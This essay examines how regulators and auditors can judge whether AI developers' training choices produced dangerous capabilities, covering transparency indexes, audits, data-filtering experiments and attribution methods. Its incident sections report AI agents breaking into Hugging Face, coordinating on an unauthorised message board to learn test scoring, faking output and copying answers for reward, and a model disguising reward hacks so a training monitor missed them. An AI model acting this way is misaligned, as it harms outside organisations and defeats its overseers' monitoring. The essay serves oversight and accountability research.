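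The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, in which their agents got into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says that the Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient, and that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to the incidents. A request for information does not establish that anyone broke the law. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, said the subjects included security, external evaluation and the monitoring of use. She did not mention training, although the Office has the power to ask about it.

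### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024, though part of the fall may reflect new indicators and stricter scoring. IBM scored 95. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group that averaged 36, and xAI tied for last place with 14.

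Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that training data was among the most opaque subjects, and that companies generally scored poorly on disclosing how they acquired their data and what it contained. Twenty of the index's indicators concern data, such as the five largest sources of each type, the purpose of each filtering method, and the mix of subject areas. Another covers whether the company discloses which abilities it optimised for in post-training, which is very close to what an assessor wants to know. Four companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the rest on the resources and methods used to build their models. The index only measures whether a company has published something, so a false account could still score well.

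Developers can publish a model's weights without disclosing the choices they made in training it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A Swiss public consortium did release its model's weights, data and training code, so full disclosure is possible, at least for a public body with no competitors.

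Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), about its model Claude Mythos Preview, is a good example of a fuller account. Its chapter on training describes how Anthropic checked its practice environments beforehand for "reward hacks", ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. Staff fixed many problems, but they missed some and trained the model on the faulty environments. Anthropic also tested the system monitoring training, which caught about 90% of a set of known reward hacks. But when Mythos Preview had up to fifty attempts at disguising hacks that the monitor had reliably caught, about 40% of them fell below the threshold for a severe warning.

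The chapter also reports an embarrassing mistake that had affected two earlier models as well. In about 8% of practice episodes, the scoring code could read the model's written reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing, and Anthropic doesn't know how much the error affected this one. After staff saw worrying behaviour in early internal use, Anthropic added environments that penalised the model for actions such as giving itself extra access or destroying files to get round an obstacle.

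This is much more useful than a general assurance that training was safe, but the public version doesn't list the environments or give the number that taught hacking, and outsiders disagree about how far Anthropic trained for that skill. Anthropic marks where it has removed text to protect intellectual property. Its internal stress-testing team can read the full version, and Anthropic promises to show it to some outside reviewers and ask them whether the redactions were appropriate.

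### Audits and the access they need

An audit can only find what the auditor has access to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) makes this point and distinguishes three kinds of access: querying a model, examining its inner workings, and examining the documents, data and code behind it.

Querying a model is cheap, since the auditor needs little more than an account and some computing credits. It can show that the model has an ability but not where the ability came from, and safeguards may hide the ability altogether. An auditor with the weights can get better evidence by training the refusals away and testing what the model can do without them, though this still doesn't show who made which training decisions. It also takes specialist staff and tight security, because a leaked copy of the weights would be a disaster for the developer and possibly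 for others.

Only the third kind of access lets an auditor find out what the developer chose in training. The auditor reads the records and data and interviews the people involved. This takes a lot of the developer's staff time, and it fails if the developer decides which files the auditor sees.

### METR's six days at OpenAI

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, got some access of this kind after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, planned to work at OpenAI's offices for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice and they spent six days there in total. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists their sources as about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged on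 an unauthorised message board, and conversations with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free credits to have AI models read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long.

Querying from outside could not have produced the results. The investigators found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how their test was scored. OpenAI had picked the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last return visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, with some overlap, chosen because the agents had used the message board. METR then substantially expanded and revised its report.

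The investigation had serious limits. The AI models that did most of the reading were often unreliable, and about 7% of the transcripts contained output that the agents had faked. The investigators couldn't question the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. OpenAI also set the dates, agreed to the seven questions in advance, and could redact almost anything that wasn't already public. METR states that it mentioned every important redaction. It also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected its drafting, but it stands by its conclusions.

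The biggest limit for judging a training choice was the scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose during training. The evidence on that came from OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had found signs that training accidentally reinforced some of the behaviour. In one case, an agent exploited a security flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and received a reward. OpenAI had little reason to invent this, so it is probably true. But METR did not see OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* before publication or check its claims. The report does say that outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings.

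METR has since gone further and proposed that outside researchers be able to run the models involved in the worst incidents and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the LessWrong posting of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the US agency that investigates air crashes, by law if companies won't agree to it. That seems right for serious incidents, because investigators who depend on a company's invitation have to consider whether they will be invited again.

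### Insiders and subpoenas

An employee can reveal a decision that nobody wrote down, or tell an investigator which file to ask for. A regulator spends almost nothing to get this information, but the employee can lose a career by giving it. SB 53 protects staff at frontier developers who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, but only if their job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. An engineer who builds practice environments might not qualify. In Europe, the AI Office runs a confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The same article quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post.

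Insiders can be wrong, since each sees a small part of a large project and some leave angry. Their reports work best as a reason to demand documents.

A subpoena is a legal demand for documents or testimony. Alabama's attorney general sent one to OpenAI in August 2026 as part of an investigation into the attack, Axios reported. A subpoena can force a company to hand over internal messages that no company would publish, and lying in response is legally risky. But subpoenas are slow and expensive, are usually issued after something has gone wrong, and can't recover information that nobody recorded.

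Inspecting training data is difficult even with a court's help. Lawyers for *The New York Times* and other newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement searched its training data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024 they told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching and that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their work. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate.

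### Proving what a model learned from

Ideally, an assessor could verify a developer's account of its data without trusting anybody. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed ways to do this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer gives the assessor the training data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights saved at intervals. The assessor repeats the training for a few of these intervals, starting from the saved copy each time, and sees whether the result closely matches the next copy. The assessor can also test a developer's claim that a batch of text came just before a saved copy, because a model should predict text unusually well just after training on it.

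Checking a developer's account by repeating part of the training run can catch a developer that substitutes a different dataset or invents part of the history. It is much less likely to catch one that leaves out a small amount of data, even though a small amount of specialised material could affect what the model can do. Repeating even 1% of a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars would cost millions. Reinforcement learning would be harder to repeat than pretraining, because the model generates much of its own practice material during training. The developer also has to cooperate from the start by saving everything.

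Without the developer's cooperation, outsiders can look for signs that a model was trained on a particular document by testing whether it predicts the text suspiciously well. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan and colleagues found that such tests barely beat guessing in most settings. Some authors put a unique string of characters in a file so they can later check whether a model can recite it. A model that can was almost certainly trained on the string. Failure to recite it is inconclusive, since the developer may have deleted the string and kept the rest of the file.

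A cheaper measure would be for the developer to compute a short digital fingerprint of its training records when training ends and lodge it with a regulator. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the records' contents, but any later change to them would produce a different one. A matching fingerprint would therefore show that nobody had altered the records since it was lodged, though not that they were accurate to begin with.

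### The case for secrecy

Developers have decent reasons not to publish all this. Practice environments are expensive to build, and rivals could save a lot of money by copying them. Publication can also be dangerous. Someone could use a detailed list of what a developer filtered out of its biology data to put that material back, and a criminal group could use a good set of hacking exercises to train its own model. Anthropic gives both commercial and safety reasons for its redactions.

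These are stronger reasons to keep the material from the public and competitors than from an assessor who is bound to confidentiality. The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, and SB 53 lets a developer redact its published documents if it explains the redactions and keeps the full text for five years. METR's investigators read raw transcripts at OpenAI's offices and did not publish most of what they saw.

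Much of what an assessor needs to know would help a competitor very little, such as whether a company rewarded its model for writing working attacks, on roughly how many tasks, and with whose approval. Companies could publish this information and keep the tasks themselves private.

Confidential access still has problems. Leaks become more likely as more people get access, and a regulator may lack the staff to understand what it receives or may grow too friendly with the companies it supervises. The public also has to trust the assessor's conclusions, and independent scientists can't spot mistakes in evidence they never see. IBM's score of 95 suggests that a company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business, but IBM isn't competing to build the most capable model, so its secrets are probably worth less to a rival than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

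## Showing that a training choice produced the capability

Suppose a developer's records show that it rewarded its model on fifty thousand exercises in writing attack code, and the finished model writes attack code very well. The exercises may have taught the model this skill, or it might have picked it up from public code and ordinary programming practice. To hold the developer accountable for producing the skill, and not just for trying to, an assessor needs to know how much difference the exercises made.

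### What would count as proof

The best proof would be to train the model once with the choice and once without it, keeping everything else the same, including the network design, the settings, the amount of data and the tests. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, so even two runs of the same recipe produce slightly different models. A careful experimenter would therefore train each version several times. Any difference between the versions larger than chance could explain would then come from the choice.

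Almost no frontier developer can afford to train a model twice to isolate the effect of one training choice, and one that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model won't train a second to satisfy a regulator. But it may have run the comparison on smaller models while planning, and an assessor should ask for those ablation results. Without them, the assessor has to rely on other people's experiments, comparisons between released products, or statistical methods that estimate what retraining would have shown.

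Even a perfect comparison can mislead if either of two training choices would have been enough to produce the capability. Suppose attack exercises or general programming practice alone would have taught the skill. Removing only one would change nothing, so the developer could truthfully say of each that it made no difference. Similarly, if two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, it would be wrong to conclude that neither fire burned it down. The remedy is to train a third version of the model with neither the exercises nor the programming practice.

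### Training with and without dangerous biology

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is the closest public approach to such a proof. Researchers from EleutherAI, which builds and studies open models, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on the full dataset and the others on filtered versions of it, and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. EleutherAI gives this as the reason the experiment supports causal claims in its blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*.

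The full filter worked in three steps.

1. A language model read 15,231 scientific papers that experts had classed as relevant to biological threats, and extracted technical terms from them. After a second check, the list had 6,178 terms, including the names of viruses and laboratory methods.
2. A simple text search looked for those terms in every training document. About nine documents in ten passed and went straight into the training data.
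3. Documents with two or more of the terms went to a classifier, a small model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell threat-related text from ordinary biology. It decided which documents to keep.

The "strong" filter skipped the third step and removed every document the search had caught. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage on better material. The "weak" filter worked the same way in the main stage but used the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 4.96%. In a test on varied documents, the word search caught 98% of the threat-related ones, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

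O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of background knowledge related to biological threats. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on this test, while random guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a harder version that presents each answer separately and counts the one the model assigns the highest probability as its choice.

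| Test | Unfiltered | Weak filter | Strong filter | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown | 42.97% | 33.99% | 35.37% | 25% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.34% | 26.77% | 24.44% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, a broad exam) | 44.92% | 44.82% | 43.21% | 25% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.05% | 57.88% | 55.53% | – |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden, but noticeably better when they were shown. The unfiltered model beat chance by 18 points and the weakly filtered one by 9, so the weak filter removed only half of the advantage. Some of the remaining advantage may be test-taking skill. Filtering hardly changed general performance, although the strong filter lowered the MMLU score by almost two points.

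The difference is unlikely to be luck. The team tried four combinations of the filters, and the models trained with them all averaged between 29.9% and 31.0% on the two biology tests, compared with 39.7% without filtering. To check whether the filter had removed so many exam-style documents that the models could no longer handle multiple-choice questions, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one further on nearly 99,000 harmless examples. Both gained about two points, and the gap between them remained.

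### Missing knowledge and hidden knowledge

A low score could also mean that a model has the knowledge but doesn't show it, as happens after refusal training. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on about 300 million tokens of threat-related papers, over 10,000 steps. If the knowledge were only suppressed, this training should restore performance quickly. The filtered models improved, but they were still worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

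For comparison, the team applied "circuit breaking" to the unfiltered model. This post-training method scrambles a model's internal processing whenever a forbidden subject comes up. The model's score returned to the unfiltered level after a small amount of further training. The protection wore off even when the team trained the model on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology, though the same training had no effect on the filtered models' scores. This is good evidence that filtering had kept the models from learning the material, while circuit breaking had only hidden what the model had learned.

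EleutherAI claims only "resistance" to tampering. The attack took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can do that can probably pay to run it for longer. Finding suitable text may be harder, since the WMDP paper reports that its datasets and tests cost over $200,000.

The team then tested whether the filtered models could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. They had another model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when given the relevant one. Filtering had kept facts out of the models without much reducing their ability to read and apply them. Adding circuit breaking to the filtered models made them much worse at using the abstracts, but every combination of defences failed against an attacker who both retrained the model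 and supplied the text.

The experiment shows only that, for these models, including the documents in training produced most of the factual knowledge. It does not show that the documents enabled the unfiltered model to help anyone build a weapon, because nobody tested that.

### From a small model to the frontier

These models were weak even for their size. On the full biology test, the unfiltered one scored 53%, while Llama 3.1 8B, a slightly larger open-weight model from Meta, scored 72%. The models handled only text, their only training in following instructions came from some examples mixed into their data, and they had no reinforcement learning. Frontier models handle more than text, are trained much further to follow instructions, and undergo reinforcement learning. They can also reason at length and search the web, so they might work out from ordinary virology what a small model could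 know only by memorising it.

The filter also had an advantage that a developer would seldom have, because the team drew its blocklist from the same collection of papers used to write the test's questions. A company worried about biological weapons in general has no such list of what someone misusing a model will need to know.

It isn't clear whether filters work better or worse as models grow. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual words and word-pieces, instead of whole documents, was more effective on larger models. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made training about 7,000 times less efficient at teaching the unwanted subject. But that model was smaller than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and a trend among small models may not hold for frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the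 opposite concern, that larger models may need more thorough filtering because they learn more from each example and can make use of whatever the filter misses. It also cites a finding that one filter was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, and leaves open whether dangerous abilities can arise from entirely harmless data.

The effect of filtering training data also depends on the subject. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues found the same contrast when they examined two 1.7-billion-parameter models from another team, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. The filtered model was only slightly harder to retrain to comply with harmful requests, and it complied more readily when prompts contained examples of compliance.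 The researchers suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for propensities such as rudeness or obedience, which need no special knowledge. An assessor therefore shouldn't cite *Deep Ignorance* to show that unfiltered data made a chatbot abusive. The paper is also poor evidence about hacking, which depends on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

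Frontier developers could narrow this uncertainty. Several say they filter their pretraining data for safety, but EleutherAI found that none described how they filtered it, how much they removed or how filtering affected the model's abilities. A $476,000 computing contract covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*, a small sum for a company that trains frontier models.

### Three generations of Stable Diffusion

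When a company changes its training for its own reasons, outsiders can sometimes compare the released versions as a natural experiment. Stability AI made such a change in 2022 to its open-weight image generator, Stable Diffusion. It had trained the 1.x versions on a huge collection of web images that included pornography and some images of child sexual abuse. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered out adult content. A third generation, SDXL, followed in July 2023.

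*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts the versions that users adapted from each generation and uploaded to Civitai, a site for sharing image and video models. It also reports the ratio of adult-tagged versions to others, which lets readers estimate how many others there were.

| Generation | Adult content in the training data | Adult-tagged versions | Ratio of adult to other versions | Other versions (calculated) |
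|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 0.49 | About 75,700 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 0.20 | About 930 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 0.69 | About 27,600 |

The raw counts overstate the filter's effect because users largely ignored 2.x for all kinds of material. There were 199 times as many adult versions of 1.x as of 2.x, but also about 81 times as many non-adult versions. After adjusting for this, adult versions were about 2.5 times as common among 1.x models as among 2.x models. The same adjustment reduces the difference for SDXL from 102-fold to 3.5-fold.

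Neither way of counting is obviously right. If people avoided 2.x because it was worse at drawing in general, the smaller figure is fairer. But if they avoided it because it couldn't produce nudity, the filter also caused much of the 81-fold drop, and dividing by total use hides that effect. Kamachee and colleagues quote a Reddit user who said people had abandoned the model because it couldn't produce nudity. Another user complained that it was also poor at celebrities and artists, which a filter for adult images wouldn't obviously explain. A few posts aren't enough to show why most users chose the models they did.

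Kamachee and colleagues name two other things that could have reduced adult use without any filter: Stability AI's changes to the model's design between generations, and a possible shift in the community's preferences. The rise in adult use with SDXL would help to rule these out if we knew that Stability AI had stopped filtering, but its report on SDXL didn't discuss adult content in the training data. Kamachee and colleagues write that the company "appears to have reverted" after the backlash against 2.0. That may well be true, but to the extent that they infer this from the rise in adult use, the rise can't also be evidence of what the filter did.

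The counts also measure what people made with the models rather than what the models could do. Anyone could train version 2.x on adult images, and apparently 186 uploaders did, or fewer if some uploaded several. The study is about sexual images of people who never consented, but its counts don't separate those from lawful adult content.

Even so, the filter probably did reduce adult use. The change was in the expected direction, the mechanism is simple, and *Deep Ignorance* shows under controlled conditions that a model is worse at producing material that was not in its training data. The reduction could be anywhere from modest to enormous.

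### Ten families of video models

The same study looked at newer video-generation models. In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues picked ten open-weight families that each had more than 10,000 downloads in the previous month. They searched for each family's name on three ordinary and three adult Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai's models. For each site, they calculated each family's share of the ordinary results and its share of the adult results. A family with a larger share of the adult results than of the ordinary ones is disproportionately popular for adult content.

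| Family | Reddit: ordinary / adult share | Civitai and archive: ordinary / adult share | What the developer said about filtering adult data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.x | 15.8% / 40.1% | 41.2% / 62.0% | One sentence in its report |
| Stable Video Diffusion | 24.0% / 45.5% | 8.8% / 7.8% | Nothing |
| HunyuanVideo | 8.7% / 6.0% | 23.7% / 15.9% | Nothing |
| LTX-Video | 10.9% / 0.5% | 2.5% / 5.9% | Nothing |
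| SeedVR2 | 4.7% / 0.0% | 0.2% / 0.1% | Nothing |
| CogVideoX | 7.9% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.7% | By email: filtered, method unspecified |
| AnimateDiff-Lightning | 7.7% / 2.3% | 5.6% / 4.0% | Nothing |
| Stable Virtual Camera | 10.1% / 4.7% | No data | Nothing |
| Cosmos | 6.0% / 0.1% | 3.7% / 3.0% | Nothing |
| Mochi 1 | 4.4% / 0.2% | 13.6% / 0.7% | Nothing |

Kamachee and colleagues identify the first four families as disproportionately used for adult material, but the results depend heavily on the platform and the measure. Only Wan, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, fits that description in every measure. HunyuanVideo had more than its share of adult results only in a separate count of finished videos on Civitai. LTX-Video had more than its share among Civitai's models but far less than its share on Reddit.

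Developers' disclosures about filtering did not consistently match how popular their models were for adult use. The developers of CogVideoX and Wan both reported filtering, but only CogVideoX was less popular for adult use. Alibaba said it filtered inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, yet in both places Wan's share of the adult results is much larger than its share of the ordinary ones. Mochi 1's developer said nothing about filtering, and its model had one of the lowest adult shares. Alibaba's filter may have been weak, or it may have worked while users added the missing material themselves. Wan may also simply be the best model available. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right from a single sentence about filtering.

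The developers disclosed just as little about other measures. None of the ten mentioned suppressing the ability after training or releasing the model in stages. Only the developer of Cosmos published anything about testing for sexual content, and none mentioned testing what happens when someone trains the model further, which is how people usually adapt these models for adult use. Five had licences that forbid non-consensual intimate images. Kamachee and colleagues checked only reports in English, so they may have missed some details. They wrote to all ten developers and received one short reply, from CogVideoX's team, which said it had filtered adult data and tested for the ability but didn't say how.

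The video study is therefore useful evidence about which models people misuse, but it is weak evidence about why because, unlike *Deep Ignorance*, it compares models without information about what each one was trained on.

### Tracing an ability to training examples

Another approach, called training data attribution, starts with the finished model and works backwards to the examples it learned from. Ideally, researchers would remove an example, retrain the model and see what changed. They would have to repeat this for every example, which *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) calls infeasible, so most methods estimate each example's effect instead.

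The best-known estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistics. It asks how the model's behaviour would change if one training example counted very slightly less. For a training example z and an answer q that someone wants to explain, the estimate is roughly

influence of z on q = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here L is the model's error, n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient, a list of how the error on z responds to a small change in each weight. If the weight changes that improve the model's prediction of z also make q more likely, the two gradients point in similar directions and z gets a high score. H describes how the error curves as the weights change, and it corrects for some weights being able to change more than others before the error rises much. A frontier model has too many weights to compute H exactly, so researchers approximate it.

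A high score predicts an effect that researchers can test by retraining. They train models on random subsets of the data and check whether the scores correctly rank the subsets by their effect. This takes a lot of computation even on a small scale. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, checking the scores by retraining took about 5,700 hours of chip time. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that work on designing the methods has largely been separate from work on evaluating them, because exact answers require retraining.

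The results so far are mixed. *Under the Influence* (2026), a controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data, found that high-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always have the property the researchers were looking for. An example can score highly because it shares some other feature with the answer. The scores might lead someone tracing a model's knowledge of a virus to papers that merely have the same style or mention the same laboratory. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed examples or gave them more weight.

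Better methods exist for some kinds of training. If every step is smooth, meaning that small changes to the data lead to small changes in the model, a computer can trace each example's effect through the whole run exactly, at least for very small changes. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) tested this while a model was acquiring a skill, by retraining from saved copies with the data in the same order. The main lesson for an assessor is that the scores' validity depended on the training recipe. A developer that wants traceable training may have to plan for it, and the method won't necessarily work on a model that someone else has already trained.

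These methods also score training examples one at a time, but an assessor needs to know the effect of a training choice, which usually covers thousands or millions of examples. If a thousand papers explain the same technique, removing any one changes almost nothing, so each might get a low score even if the model learned the technique entirely from them. For now, attribution is most useful for choosing which category of data to investigate. An assessor could then ask the developer for an ablation of that category.

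### Why reinforcement learning is harder to trace

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data, and each round of rewards changes what it generates next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) describes this as a circular dependency between the data and the model.

Suppose that during training a model happens to find a trick for breaking into a server and receives a reward. It then tries the trick more often, gets better at it and receives more rewards. To find out how much the first success mattered, a researcher could delete that attempt and leave the later ones unchanged. The later attempts would still teach the trick, so the first would look unimportant. Or the researcher could delete the attempt and let the model practise afresh from that point, in which case it might never find the trick. With a fixed dataset, both methods give the same answer. *Data Attribution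 in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that they give different answers once a learner shapes its own future data, and that researchers have to say which one they mean.

The method in *A Snapshot of Influence* avoids the problem by looking at one short stretch of training at a time. But the paper acknowledges that the resulting scores can't be clearly interpreted as showing what would have happened otherwise, which is what an assessor wants to know. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) still describes attribution in this phase of language-model training as a critical gap.

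In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour in a small language model through reinforcement learning, so that he knew its true cause, and then tested whether attribution methods could find that cause. The methods seemed to do well, but so did a control that ignored the behaviour and ranked training steps only by how much they changed the weights. It did more than four times better than chance, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best method that targeted the behaviour. After Nautiyal corrected for how fluent the model's text was, the attempts that appeared responsible changed from one run to the next. He concludes that a single run cannot show which attempts produced the behaviour, and a frontier developer normally has only one run.

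An assessor rarely needs to know which attempt taught the model a skill. The developer chose to include a set of environments, and it can test the effect of the whole set. It can take the copy of the model saved just before reinforcement learning and continue the training twice, once with the hacking environments and once without them. This avoids repeating pretraining, although reinforcement learning is now expensive too, and Nautiyal's results are a reason to run each version more than once.

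A less expensive check is to test the copies of the model saved before and after the stage of training that included the hacking exercises. If the earlier copy could already break into servers, the exercises didn't create the skill, though they may have improved it. Testers have to try hard to draw the skill out of the earlier copy, because a model fresh from pretraining may have it but follow instructions too poorly to show it. If the skill appears only in the later copy, something in that stage produced it, but not necessarily the exercises, because the developer may have added programming tasks and new tools at the same time.

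### Mistaking knowledge for ability and correlation for cause

Two mistakes are easy to make with all of this evidence. One is to treat knowledge as if it were ability. WMDP-Bio asks about facts, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that a real biological threat may also depend on abilities such as interpreting images and using tools. A high score doesn't prove that a model could guide a novice through laboratory work. A low score doesn't prove that it couldn't, since the filtered models did so well once they had the right page in front of them. A developer that says it removed a capability by filtering should therefore have tested the model with documents and a search engine, if customers will have them. (O'Brien and colleagues add that a person with the same search engine could find the documents without the model, which limits how much help the model gives.)

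The other mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause. When a company sets a target score for hacking, trains its model for it and reaches it, general improvements might still have produced the same score. A developer defending itself can just as easily make this mistake, by saying that it filtered its data and that its model is safe, and implying that the filtering made it safe.

A training choice can have the opposite of its intended effect. O'Brien and colleagues expected that training a filtered model on false biology papers, written by another model, would make it even more ignorant, but it scored higher afterwards on several of their tests. They think the fake papers made the model familiar enough with biological language to guess better. A developer who didn't make this comparison could have sincerely reported the fake papers as a safety measure.

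## Judging whether the capability was foreseeable

O'Brien and colleagues did not expect their fake biology papers to raise a filtered model's scores. Nobody would blame them, since they were experimenting on small models to find out what would happen. A company whose model turns out to be good at breaking into computers might offer a similar excuse, admitting that its training produced the ability but saying it had no way of knowing beforehand that it would.

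Foresight matters to blame because people can only avoid results they have reason to expect. A company can still owe an explanation for an ability that surprised it, and under strict liability it can owe damages. But in a negligence case, the injured person generally must show that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have foreseen a risk of that kind of harm and taken more care. A company that never looked for the risk can therefore be as negligent as one that knew about it and carried on.

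Two lawsuits over one fire show how much a judgment of foreseeability can depend on the evidence. In 1951 the crew of the *Wagon Mound* carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working and caught fire. The wharf's owner sued the company that had chartered the ship and lost, because the trial judge had found that the crew could not reasonably have known that such oil would burn on water. The owners of two damaged ships then sued and won, using different evidence about what the *Wagon Mound*'s engineer should have known. The appeal judges held that he should have recognised a small risk, and that a small risk was enough when stopping the spill would have cost nothing. So a developer can have a duty to consider a capability even if it is unlikely to emerge.

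### What there was to foresee

A developer might foresee that its model will improve in general, that it will gain a particular ability, or that someone will be harmed. Every frontier developer spends money on training because it expects general improvement. If an assessor counted that expectation as foreseeing every capability that followed, they could not distinguish careful companies from careless ones. If the assessor instead required a forecast of which flaws a model would find in which programs, no developer would meet the standard.

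British judges took a middle position in *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963). Workmen had left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The workmen's employer was liable because a burn from a paraffin lamp was foreseeable, even though nobody could have predicted the explosion. By analogy, an assessor should ask whether the developer could have foreseen the kind of ability (say, breaking into ordinary business networks without expert help) and the kind of harm that would follow.

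Foreseeing harm also requires thinking about who will use the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) says that planning has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. It finds that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Immature methods are a fair excuse for an incomplete list but a poor one for having no list, since developers need no special method to realise that criminals would want help breaking into computers.

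### The argument from surprise

Developers do have a serious argument that particular abilities are hard to predict. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that AI only looks as if its makers target specific capabilities with a diverse set of techniques. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks those techniques mostly harness an intelligence that comes from pretraining. Developers measure how well a model has learned to predict by its loss on text it has not seen:

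loss = −(1/N) × Σ log p(next token)

Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p is the probability that the model gave the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. Loss can fall in a very regular pattern as developers add computing power. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computing power.

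But loss is an average over all tokens, so a large improvement in a rare skill can barely change it. Suppose one token in a million belongs to code for attacking computers, and the model goes from giving each of those tokens a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. The model is now much better at writing attack code, but its average loss has fallen by only about 0.000002, which is too little to see on a chart. A developer could therefore forecast its next model's loss perfectly and still not know whether that model would be able to hack.

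When OpenAI published its loss figures in November 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss (quoted in thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). This is probably true of the whole list of abilities, but it is less convincing about any single ability that a company was deliberately working on.

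### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The best-known evidence that capabilities can appear unexpectedly is a 2022 paper by Jason Wei and colleagues, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. The paper defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of its examples, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than about 13 billion parameters were almost useless at arithmetic, and performance improved abruptly at that size.

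Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the tests. If a task has k steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and the test gives no credit unless every step is right, then the model passes with probability pᵏ (assuming that success at one step doesn't affect the others). For a ten-step task, such as a long attack on a computer network, this gives:

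| Success at each step | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

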